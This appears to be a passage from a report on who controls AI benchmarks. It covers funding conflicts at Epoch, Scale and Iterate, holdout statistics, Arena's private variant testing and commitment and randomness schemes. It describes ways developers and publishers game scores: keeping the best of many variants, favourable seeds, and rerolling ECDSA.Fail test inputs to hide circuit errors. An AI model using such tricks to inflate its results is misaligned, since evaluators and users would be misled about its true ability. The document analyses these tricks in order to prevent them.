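Epoch's control of the scorer is easier to follow because Epoch keeps a public list of changes. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per problem. In January 2026 it found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem and re-graded earlier answers. All five model settings that gained from the correction were OpenAI's. Because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, this would look suspicious if the change were unexplained, but Epoch named the models and gave the reason. Leading models are also the most likely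 to have had a correct answer to a hard problem wrongly rejected. Outsiders still cannot confirm the correction, because the problem is private.

Epoch has also taken money from xAI to assess Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* discloses the payment near the top. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Technical errors affected eight of its 48 attempts, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong, so the payment evidently did not lead to lenient scoring here.

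Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* commits Epoch to offering this access uniformly and giving nobody exclusive rights. OpenAI therefore doesn't have the advantage on this collection that it has on the older problems, but a developer that can afford the fee will still have a checker that others lack.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

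In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead AI work at Meta and kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale's SEAL leaderboards have ranked Meta's models.

Before the deal, the answer to most of the eight questions about SEAL was "Scale", including who held the private tasks and who could retire a test. All of those answers could have stayed the same afterwards, so a map of control would miss the change unless it also showed who owns the publisher.

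Ownership does not by itself give Meta access to the tasks. A shareholder may have no right to inspect a company's files, and Meta would lose part of its investment if a scandal damaged Scale. But Meta also gains if its models rank well, and a former chief executive may know how the tests work. To complete the map, an outsider would need Scale to answer some specific questions:

- Can anyone now at Meta read the private tasks, and did anyone who moved there work on them?
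- Does Wang take part in board decisions about SEAL?
- Does any contract to supply Meta with training data cover material that shares authors or sources with the leaderboards?

A general assurance of independence would leave all of these open.

### A small publisher that lists its own conflicts

Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, built the Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark (IBIB, or IB²). The protocol paper, *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), ranks 11 systems from other companies on 128 private tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. Some of those companies compete with Iterate.ai.

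Iterate appears in almost every row of the map. It paid for the study, including $245.99 in model costs, and reports receiving no free credits or discounts from the companies whose models it tested. It also designed the tasks and wrote the reference answers. An Iterate employee decides when to use the reserve of unseen tasks. This study used all of them, so none remain for checking the results.

No Iterate product appears in the ranking, which removes the most obvious opportunity for favouritism. Stenstrom and colleagues do not claim that this solves the problem. They built the tasks while working with Iterate's own systems, so the test may favour similar systems. They also disclose that the ranked companies had no chance to reply before publication.

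A company with no part in making a benchmark can also limit what the benchmark's publisher reports. The study compared several hosting companies because the same model can perform differently depending on which one runs it. One of these companies bans benchmarking in its terms of service, and the authors withheld its name.

The authors accept that readers cannot disprove results from a private set of tasks, and that their own safeguards do not fully answer this objection. They publish the procedure, invented sample tasks and the code, so others can apply the method to tasks that Iterate does not control. They cite SEAL and ARC Prize as precedents for credible private evaluation and say that both disclose more than Iterate does. But few publishers are as frank as Iterate about conflicts of interest, and most of the information about who controls its benchmark came from the authors themselves.

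### Conditions for independent evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems from outside the companies that build them, sets conditions for independent evaluation. The conditions cover the evaluator's access, its pay and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest.

An evaluator needs enough access to the system to support its conclusions. Epoch wrote and maintained FrontierMath, but OpenAI's first o3 score on it was not independent because OpenAI ran the test. Access can come with restrictions on publishing, such as OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

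An evaluator's pay must not depend on the results. A bonus for a high score would break this condition. A flat fee meets it, but the prospect of repeat work can still give the evaluator a weaker incentive to produce good results. If a satisfied developer has an 80% chance of returning with another $100,000 job and a disappointed one has a 30% chance, a good result is worth an average of $50,000 more to the evaluator than a bad one. Epoch's commitment to publish Grok 4's results whatever they were prevents it from withholding a bad score, but xAI could still hire a different evaluator next time.

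Recusal means that a person with a stake in the outcome takes no part in the evaluation. It works when an organisation has other people who can do the job. Scale could exclude Wang from decisions about SEAL and continue running it. At Iterate, every author works for the company with the conflict, so recusal would leave nobody to run the study, and it would need an outside evaluator.

### Signs of undisclosed control

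Outsiders had several clues about FrontierMath before Epoch explained the terms. Each of the following signs is a reason to ask the publisher a direct question, though none proves that a developer has hidden influence.

- **A developer announces a score on a private test that the publisher did not run.** The developer must have obtained the questions somehow. With o3 this was the clearest clue.
- **A sponsor's name appears on the day of a product launch.** The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated the day of the o3 announcement, did.
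- **The acknowledgement is vague.** Words such as "support" or "partnership" do not tell readers who owns the tasks or who can read them.
- **Contributors cannot name the client.** Confidentiality about the problems is normal on a private benchmark. A publisher that will not say whether a developer is paying may be under a contract that forbids it.
- **One developer's results come from a different set of tasks.** The 180 problems in OpenAI's runs and the 290 in Epoch's are an example, although sets also change for ordinary reasons.
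- **Senior staff or shares move between a publisher and a developer.** The publisher's own benchmark pages may not mention this, so business news is a better place to look.

Scores can provide a further clue if the publisher reports them separately for tasks a developer could read and tasks it could not. Suppose the developer scores 40% on the first group and 25% on the second, while rivals that could read neither group score 30% and 27%. The rivals' gap of 3 points suggests that the first group is slightly easier. The developer's gap is 15 points, so access may account for the other 12. But with groups as small as those in Tier 4, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

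### What disclosure alone cannot do

Sarma and colleagues call for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties. Such disclosure would have spared FrontierMath's contributors an unpleasant surprise and let readers know in December 2024 that OpenAI could read the test. But OpenAI would still have had the problems. Readers can learn from disclosure that a developer could have gained an advantage, but not whether it did or how many points to take off its score.

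Disclosure also does not make a promise enforceable. Putting the no-training promise in writing would have settled its wording and given Epoch something to rely on in a dispute, but it would not have let anyone inspect OpenAI's training data to check whether the company had kept it.

Disclosure also achieves less when it comes late. The mathematicians who learned of OpenAI's involvement in January 2025 had already handed over their problems, which OpenAI owned. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without waiting for complaints.

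## Deciding what stays secret and who gets access

A benchmark's publisher can do little about how developers use tasks they have already read. It has more control earlier, when it decides which tasks to publish and who may test models on the rest. It can publish all the tasks, some of them, or none, or release them after use. It also has to decide how much to reveal about its procedures, such as how it selects tasks and checks the scorer.

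### Publishing everything

HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, is almost fully public. Truong and colleagues note in their paper on public and private benchmarks that HELM publishes its prompts, model outputs and scoring scripts, so anyone can rerun a test or dispute a grade. It withholds some medical items to protect patients.

Making test problems public can lead to contamination, where models are trained on the problems later used to test them. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. That split is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the recent problems may have been harder.

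Defenders of full openness argue that hidden parts favour whoever has privileged access, and that publishers should deal with contamination by adding new tasks. Adding tasks works if good ones are cheap. Esposito and Zhang expect them to become more expensive, because a task separates the leading models only if it is near the limit of what they can do, and few people can write such tasks. On micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, they found that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This shows that hard tasks cost more, but not that their price is rising.

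### Keeping a partial holdout

A publisher can release most of its tasks for practice and keep the rest as a holdout set. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely reason.

Scores from a small held-out set are noisy. If a model passes each of n independent tasks with probability p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 tasks but 5 points with 100 held-out tasks, so the model could easily score 42% or 58% on the held-out set.

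Detecting contamination is harder still, because the public and hidden scores are both noisy. If the publisher splits 1,000 tasks into 900 public and 100 hidden ones, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 5.3 points, so contamination that adds less than about 10 points can go unnoticed. An even split cuts the standard error to 3.2 points but leaves developers with only 500 tasks for practice. FrontierMath's holdout had only 50 problems, which made contamination even harder to detect.

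Ranking two models on a holdout is somewhat easier because both attempt the same tasks. If their results were independent, the difference between two models scoring near 50% would have a standard error of 7.1 points on 100 tasks. If the models' results differ on only 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4.5 points. Even then, a lead of less than 9 points is weak evidence that one model is better.

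A publisher can also release the questions and withhold only the answers. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) describes three classes of access for its test of security agents. The open class supports public comparison, the gated class withholds the reference answers, and the private class lets a company test agents on its own data without sending that data outside the company. The open and private classes are available, but the gated leaderboard is still only planned.

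### Hiding all the tasks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the images for its face recognition tests secret, often even after a test ends. Vendors submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them itself and so doesn't have to share the images. NIST publishes its protocols and detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups.

NIST's method does not work for language models that run only on their developers' computers. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards block models that may already have seen the prompts.

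Hidden tasks offer less protection when the publisher also sells training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines this conflict, with Scale AI as its main example. Even if a company keeps its test tasks out of the data it sells, the same experts may write training answers for a customer and later judge that customer's model, which will have learned to write the way those experts like.

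Bansal and Maini simulated this with two AI models in place of two companies' experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude judged which answers were better:

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
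|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing the judge moved the result by almost 12 points, too much to be explained by chance. But the experiment cannot show whether Claude favoured the copy it had helped train, or whether that copy was better and GPT-4o underrated it. The judges were also models, so the result is only indirect evidence about human experts. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in SEAL's rankings at the time.

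They propose that evaluators publish their financial ties to developers. They also suggest barriers between divisions, like those financial firms use to manage conflicts of interest. A benchmark publisher would then have separate staff for training data and for evaluation, which is a stronger protection than separating only the tasks.

### A simulation of private holdouts

In October 2026 Dave and colleagues published a simulation of what happens to a whole market when benchmarks become private. The simulation has six developers, 13 benchmarks and 40 monthly rounds. Each developer's model has a level in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each benchmark weights these areas differently. Developers cannot see the exact weights, but they estimate them from their scores and invest accordingly.

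For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the simulated customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. They then compared a market where all benchmarks were public with one where all were private.

When language models made the developers' decisions, private holdouts narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all 10 runs. When the decisions followed simple rules instead, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

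The gap widened on some benchmarks because the hidden tests weighted the six areas differently from the public ones. Clinical Reasoning mostly tests knowledge, but the 13 benchmarks together give more weight to reasoning, so developers had built models that reasoned better. The private version of Clinical Reasoning moved some of the credit from knowledge to reasoning, which raised scores without benefiting customers.

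Suppose a model has a reasoning level of 80 and a knowledge level of 60. A public test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 gives it 67. If the hidden version weights them equally, the model scores 70 without having improved. On a test that originally gave reasoning the 0.65, the same change would lower the score from 73 to 70. If the original scores of 67 and 73 were both higher than customers' satisfaction, the change would widen the gap between score and satisfaction on the first test and narrow it on the second.

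Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which the hidden tests kept the public weights. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. A publisher with a holdout should therefore make sure it tests the same mix of skills as the public tasks, for instance by randomly splitting each skill's tasks between the two sets.

The simulation cannot show how many real benchmarks would improve if they became private. The researchers chose the benchmark weights, the direction in which the hidden weights moved and the formula for satisfaction. Four of the 13 results change direction when measured against only the customers who care most about safety. When the researchers included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs.

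The simulation also gives little evidence about how developers would react to secrecy. In the rule-based runs, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same models with different weights. Memorised answers are included only in that change in weights, mixed with other effects, so the simulation cannot isolate memorisation, which is the problem most publishers want a holdout to solve.

### Releasing tasks after use

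Secrecy can also be temporary. Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad", in which even the types of task stay secret until the test. Organisers publish the rules and resource limits in advance, and developers submit a fixed version of their model before anyone outside the task committee sees the problems. The organisers run every model with the same harness, then release the tasks, scoring code and harness. They can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed tasks beforehand, so outsiders can later check that nobody changed them.

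Outsiders can find faulty tasks after the release, but by then the ranking is public. For bugs found during the evaluation, Cruz and Aji propose that the organisers disclose the fault, repair the scorer and rerun every submission. They would also bar task authors from entering models in the same round, or at least require strict separation.

The main drawback is that every round needs new tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task for training environments, and at those prices 500 tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare. If the best model scores 60% one year and 55% the next, the second test may have been harder. Organisers can check this by running an older open model on both sets. If its score drops from 50% to 42%, the new tasks are probably harder.

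The rule that models must stay fixed is also easier to enforce for open models, because organisers can keep a copy. When a model runs on its developer's computers, organisers have to rely on the developer's commitment not to change it.

### Secret tasks and open procedures

A publisher can hide its live tasks and still explain who governs the benchmark, how it chooses task authors, how it tests for contamination and when it retires a task. Esposito and Zhang argue that openness about live tasks lowers a benchmark's validity, while openness about procedure raises it. By validity they mean roughly how well the benchmark distinguishes between leading models. In their model, it changes from one period to the next as follows:

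next validity = (1 − δ) × current validity + A,

where δ is the share of validity lost in each period and A is the amount that renewal adds. Publishing live tasks raises δ because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedures raises A because outsiders can hold the publisher to account, which improves the renewal.

Over time, validity settles at A/δ. Suppose a benchmark loses 10% of its validity a year if its tasks are secret and 30% if they are public. Renewal adds 20 units a year if the procedures are open and 10 if they are secret. The long-run levels are then:

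| | Open procedures | Secret procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Secret live tasks | 200 | 100 |
| Public live tasks | 67 | 33 |

Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of both effects without measuring either. Their model also omits the benefit of readers finding faults in public tasks, and readers of SWE-bench Verified found many. In this example, publishing the tasks would have to triple the annual renewal, from 20 units to 60, to match the best combination. That seems hard to achieve for most benchmarks, but perhaps not for one with a badly broken scorer. Reviewers with private access could find many of the same faults while the tasks stay private.

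Truong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They divide a benchmark into its content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) and its design (the ability it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability). They propose keeping the content private and changing it regularly, while making the design fully public.

Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American university admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They also examine NIST's face recognition test, SEAL, Arena and HELM, and find that none fully meets their standard.

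The proposal is unclear about whether scoring rules should be private. It counts the method of combining results as private content, but its conclusion lists "scoring methods" among the things to disclose. A publisher has to settle this, because hiding the weights can have benefits. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, so the person under evaluation has to spread their effort.

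In the earlier example of a developer with 10 units of effort, the publisher could toss a coin to decide whether coding gets a weight of 0.8 and writing 0.2, or the reverse. The developer would do best on average by splitting its effort evenly, which is also best for users. But the publisher must keep the result secret until the models are final, and be able to prove afterwards that it did not choose the weights to favour a particular developer. Publishing both sets of weights and the method of drawing between them would keep most of the benefit while requiring less trust in the publisher.

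### Private testing on Arena

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so there is no fixed set of tasks to hide. The more important decisions are who may test unreleased models on its scorer, how many they may test, and which scores become public.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on Arena.

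Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew they could test several private models. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI tested. A policy open to every developer could still mostly benefit large companies, because they have more variants to test.

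Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that connects its own model to Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of such data to see whether it helps. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's.

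### How much the best of N variants overstates a score

Suppose a developer tests N variants with the same true rating θ and publishes only the highest score. Random variation in the votes gives variant i a measured rating of θ + σZᵢ, where σ is the standard error and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

The probability that one draw is below z is Φ(z), so the probability that all N are below z is Φ(z)ᴺ. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest draw, NΦ(z)ᴺ⁻¹φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. The average value of the highest draw is therefore

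a(N) = ∫ z N Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ φ(z) dz,

with the integral taken over all values of z. The published rating overstates the true one by a(N) × σ on average.

On Arena's rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, the standard error σ of a model's rating after n votes against equally strong opponents is roughly 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

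| Variants tested | a(N) | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Arena estimates about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, using a simulation based on its real data. Singh and colleagues give much larger figures of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. These two figures are inconsistent, because under the formula the first requires a standard deviation of 65 points between measured ratings and the second requires 27.

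Most of the disagreement arises because Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality, while Arena counted only the error from random votes. If the true ratings of the variants have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured rating exceeds the average variant's true rating by a(N) × √(τ² + σ²). On average, a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is noise. With 10 variants, τ = 20 and σ = 11, the total lead is 35 points, of which 27 are real and 8 are noise.

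Arena says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, so it does not regard the 27 points as a distortion. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to know how well Arena's voters like the released model, but less so for someone comparing developers, because a rival allowed only one attempt cannot choose among several variants. The variant that Arena's voters prefer also may not be the best for other work.

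Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the ratings are not evidence of a real difference. But a developer that published only the higher rating would still have gained several places by luck.

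The formula also applies to hidden task sets. On a 100-task holdout, where the standard error is 5 points, the best of 27 variants, each with a true pass rate of 50%, would score about 60% on average. Variants of one model often fail the same tasks, which reduces this inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, it halves to about 5 points. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, limits the problem by giving feedback on one part of the test data and basing the final ranking on another.

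### Llama 4 and Arena's current policy

In April 2025, Meta put a variant on Arena's public leaderboard that differed from the model it released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta had not made it clear enough that this variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons, added the released model to the leaderboard and said it would change its policy.

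Under the version of the policy that Arena last updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that tests an unreleased model must:

- confirm in writing that it is identical to the model it intends to release;
- make it public within two weeks of the score's release;
- give Arena access to it for at least 30 days.

Arena marks the score as preliminary until the official release. If the developer misses the two-week deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

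These rules would have covered the Llama 4 case, but Arena may not detect a small change from votes alone. With 1,000 votes for each version, the difference between the two ratings has a standard error of about 16 points, so a drop of less than about 30 points could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompts would be a more sensitive check.

The rules also do not limit how many variants a developer may test. In its 2025 reply, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until that model received 2,000 new votes. New votes help because the developer did not use them to choose the winner. If Arena combined them with 1,000 earlier votes, the 22-point inflation from 27 equal variants would fall to about 7 points, and it would disappear if Arena used only the new votes.

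Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. With three equal variants and 1,000 votes each, the highest score would be inflated by 9 points on average. A developer could also get around the limit by testing several batches in succession. A smaller step would be to publish only the total number of variants, which would let readers work out how much of a lead might be luck without making developers reveal the scores of models they never released.

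## Fixing tasks and scoring rules in versioned challenge classes

A developer can raise a model's reported score by testing several variants and publishing the best result, and a benchmark's publisher can similarly affect the ranking by choosing where to look for faulty tasks. Suppose models A and B take a test of 500 tasks. Both solve the same 250, A alone solves another 50 and B alone another 60, so B leads by 62% to 60%. The publisher then looks for faults among the tasks that A failed, finds 20 faulty ones that only B had solved, and removes them. A now leads with 300 out of 480 (62.5%) to B's 290 (60.4%).

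All 20 faults may be real, since a search through any large group of tasks will probably find some, as it did in SWE-bench Verified. The bias comes from searching only the tasks on which one model did badly.

A publisher can rule this out by committing to the test and the procedure for correcting it in the specification of a challenge class, before anyone sees a score.

### What a challenge class has to fix

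A class has seven parts. Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026), in *The FrontierOR Challenge*, fill in nearly all of them for a competition that starts in January 2027. Teams use AI agents to design algorithms for planning problems such as delivery routes and crew schedules. This is how the first stage of its main track works:

| Part of the class | FrontierOR Challenge |
|---|---|
| Task family | 60 optimisation problems from a published set of 180, each with a written statement and a data format |
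| Sampling rule | Organisers choose the 60 problems, then generate random cases until each set has "the desired difficulty" |
| Scorer | A program checks every constraint, recomputes the result and divides it by a frozen reference |
| Harness | Each algorithm runs in a sealed environment with no network and a published list of software |
| Resource limits | Two virtual processors, 4 GB of memory, and 10 seconds, 60 seconds or 5 minutes per case |
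| Access rules | Practice cases are open to registered teams; scored cases stay private; one submission a day |
| Changes and retirement | Final-stage rules appear a week before that stage starts; organisers settle questions of scoring |

The reference has to stay fixed because replacing it can change the ranking. Suppose two teams are minimising costs in two cases, each with a reference cost of 100. Team X reaches costs of 80 and 100, and team Y reaches 100 and 82. The score for each case is the reference divided by the team's cost, so X averages 1.125 and Y averages 1.110. If the organisers then replace the first reference with 80, the lowest cost anyone has found for that case, X's average falls to 1.000 and Y's falls to 1.010, which puts Y ahead even though neither team's costs have changed.

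If a scorer gives slightly different results on each run, the challenge class also needs to fix the number of runs and the margin by which a new submission must win. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le tested a check that compared one run of a new training program with one run of the old. The new program differed only in a variable's name, yet the check accepted it as an improvement 8 times out of 20.

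The FrontierOR rules leave some choices to the organisers. They do not define "desired difficulty" numerically, so outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers stopped generating cases at the right point. The organisers will also announce the number of finalists only when the first stage ends, when they will already know the ranking. They could fix both problems by publishing a numerical difficulty target and the number of finalists in advance.

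### Committing to a test before anyone takes it

The cryptographic fingerprint that Cruz and Aji would publish before a test is called a commitment. It works in six steps:

1. The publisher puts the tasks, answers, scorer and harness settings into one file. It also generates a salt, a secret random number of 32 bytes.
2. It runs the file and the salt through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one.
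3. It publishes the hash, with the name and version of the class, somewhere it cannot edit later.
4. Developers submit their systems, and the publisher runs the test and publishes the scores.
5. When it retires the tasks, it releases the file and the salt.
6. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published string.

The commitment is C = H(class ‖ version ‖ file ‖ salt), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. Including the version stops a publisher from reusing an old commitment for a new test.

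The salt prevents anyone from working out the answer key by guessing. A key for ten true-or-false questions has only 1,024 possible versions, so without a salt anyone could hash them all and see which one matched. With a secret 32-byte salt, they would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ numbers.

A publisher that wants to keep most of its tasks private can hash each task separately, with its own salt, and later open a few at random. If it swapped 20 of 500 tasks after committing to the hashes, opening 50 at random would expose at least one swap about 88% of the time. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes an earlier system, TRUCE, in which an auditor chooses the items to open. It points out that others cannot check whether the auditor chose fairly.

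A matching hash proves that the publisher did not alter the file after step 3. It does not prove that the tasks were fair, that the answers were right, that no developer had seen them, or that the publisher used the committed scorer. To check which scorer was used, someone has to run the committed one again on the saved answers. If the scorer calls a judge model on another company's servers, the file contains only the model's name, and that company can change the model without changing the hash.

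A publisher could also commit to ten variants of a test and later open only the one whose results it liked. Each version of a class should therefore allow only one commitment, and the results should be void if the publisher never opens that commitment.

### Three systems that use commitments

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose having AI judges commit to their scores. A judge grades an anonymous answer and records a hash computed from its score and a salt on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. The judge receives the identity of the model that wrote the answer only after recording the hash. It then releases the score and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash.

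They tested whether judges need the writer's name hidden by having seven models grade three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name. Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B's answers to political questions an average of 1.56 points higher when the name was shown. But the evidence is weak. On factual questions, one of 18 pairs of judge and writer showed a difference significant at the 5% level, and on subjective questions two of 18 did. Chance alone would produce about one in each group.

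The proposal locks the scores but not the questions or the judge's instructions. It also relies on the judge not receiving the writer's name before committing. An operator that runs both the judge and the candidate could privately pass the name to the judge without changing the blockchain record.

In a forecasting benchmark, nobody knows the answers when participants commit to their forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents forecast events listed on the prediction market Polymarket. Each agent publishes a hash of the round number, its probabilities and a 32-byte salt. After the deadline, it reveals the probabilities, and an outside settlement system later supplies the outcomes. The organisers therefore cannot adjust the answer key, but someone still has to select the questions for each round, and that choice can favour agents that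 are good at a particular subject.

ORO is a platform where people submit AI agents, independent operators called validators run them, and the best agents earn rewards on a blockchain. According to ORO's *Architecture*, each benchmark release contains a public set of qualifying tasks and a hidden set for the final race. Before any evaluation starts, ORO attaches a SHA-256 hash to the race that identifies the whole release. Validators check that the files they download belong to that release, and ORO has to start a new suite to change the tasks.

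This ensures that every validator runs the same test, but outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the test is good, because ORO keeps the hidden tasks and the full specification private. ORO's server supplies both the files and the hash, so anyone who wants evidence independent of ORO should save a copy of the hash when a race opens.

### Drawing the test inputs after submission

Participants may still be able to manipulate a fixed scorer if they can influence which inputs it uses. ECDSA.Fail is an open competition to shrink a quantum circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve, a step in a possible future attack on Bitcoin's signatures. The score is the number of qubits the circuit needs multiplied by the average number of resource-intensive operations it performs, and lower is better.

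The scorer tests each circuit on 9,024 inputs that it derives from a hash of the circuit, so participants cannot tune a circuit to a known list of inputs. But they can add pairs of operations that cancel out. These change the hash, and therefore the test inputs, without changing the circuit's function or cost. The format allows 2⁴⁸ such variations, and a participant can try them privately until one gives a good result.

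Rerolling in this way can hide errors. If a circuit fails on a share ε of all inputs, it passes a random set of 9,024 with probability (1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴. At an error rate of 0.1%, about one set in 8,300 shows no errors, so a computer can find one. At 1%, a participant would need more than 2¹³⁰ attempts on average, far more than the format allows. Rerolling can hide error rates up to roughly 0.37%.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) classified 400 accepted entries and found that 19 mainly rerolled the test inputs. The true number of rerolls is probably higher, because the paper classified entries as improvements if they combined a reroll with a real improvement.

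However, rerolling explains little of the competition's overall progress. Participants cut the score by 86.1% in about eight weeks. When Long and colleagues re-tested 42 accepted circuits on the same 50,000 inputs, the circuits almost always gave the right answer, and adjusting for their errors barely changed the trend. Errors matter more in a full attack, which chains about 28 additions. In a rough estimate for that case, some of the apparent improvements shrank or reversed.

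*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) notes that rerolling can change a circuit's reported cost as well as whether it passes, because the scorer averages the cost over the same test inputs. In the paper's independent check, the circuits and analysis were fixed before fresh inputs were generated. Zanolini and Le recommend the same order for the competition.

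The fresh inputs have to come from a source that neither side can influence. One option is a public randomness beacon, which publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) defines an ideal beacon as one that nobody can predict or manipulate. NIST runs a beacon and describes how to use it for an audit. The auditor publishes a statement S of what will be sampled, waits for a later beacon value R, and uses Hash(S ‖ R) as the seed from which a program generates the sample. Some election auditors similarly fix the list of ballots before they make a public random draw.

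Drawing new inputs for every submission leaves a smaller loophole, because an author could resubmit a faulty circuit until it passed. A circuit with an error rate of 0.01% passes 9,024 random inputs about 41% of the time. The organisers can limit submissions, charge for them, or use the same inputs for every entry in a round so that copies of a circuit all get the same result.

### When the publisher chooses the seed

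Many publishers generate tasks from a secret seed so that participants cannot prepare for them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) creates its hidden engineering cases by changing the numbers in public ones. Anyone can read the program that does this, but only the operator knows the seed. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that speed up scientific software, uses one secret seed for practice scores and another for final grades.

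A secret seed protects the test from participants, but the publisher can still choose a seed that favours one model. If two equally able models each solve half of all tasks independently, the gap between their scores on 100 random tasks has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A publisher that tried 27 seeds and kept the one most favourable to model A would give it an average lead of about 14 points. The same best-of-N effect inflates scores on Arena, but here the publisher does the selecting.

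Committing to the seed does not prevent this, because the publisher can try out seeds on existing models before it commits. It can solve the problem by combining its own secret with a beacon value:

seed = H(s ‖ R),

where s is the publisher's secret and R is a beacon value that does not exist yet. The publisher commits to s and names the time at which it will take R. Developers then submit fixed versions of their systems. Once the beacon has published R, the publisher calculates the seed, generates the tasks and runs the test. Developers cannot work out the tasks because they do not know s, and the publisher cannot choose them because it could not predict R. When it retires the tasks, it reveals s and anyone can generate them again.

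This also works for tasks written by hand, if the publisher commits to a large pool and uses the seed to pick from it. A publisher that dislikes the draw could still refuse to reveal s, so the class has to treat an unopened commitment as a void round.

### What sponsors left to their own judgement

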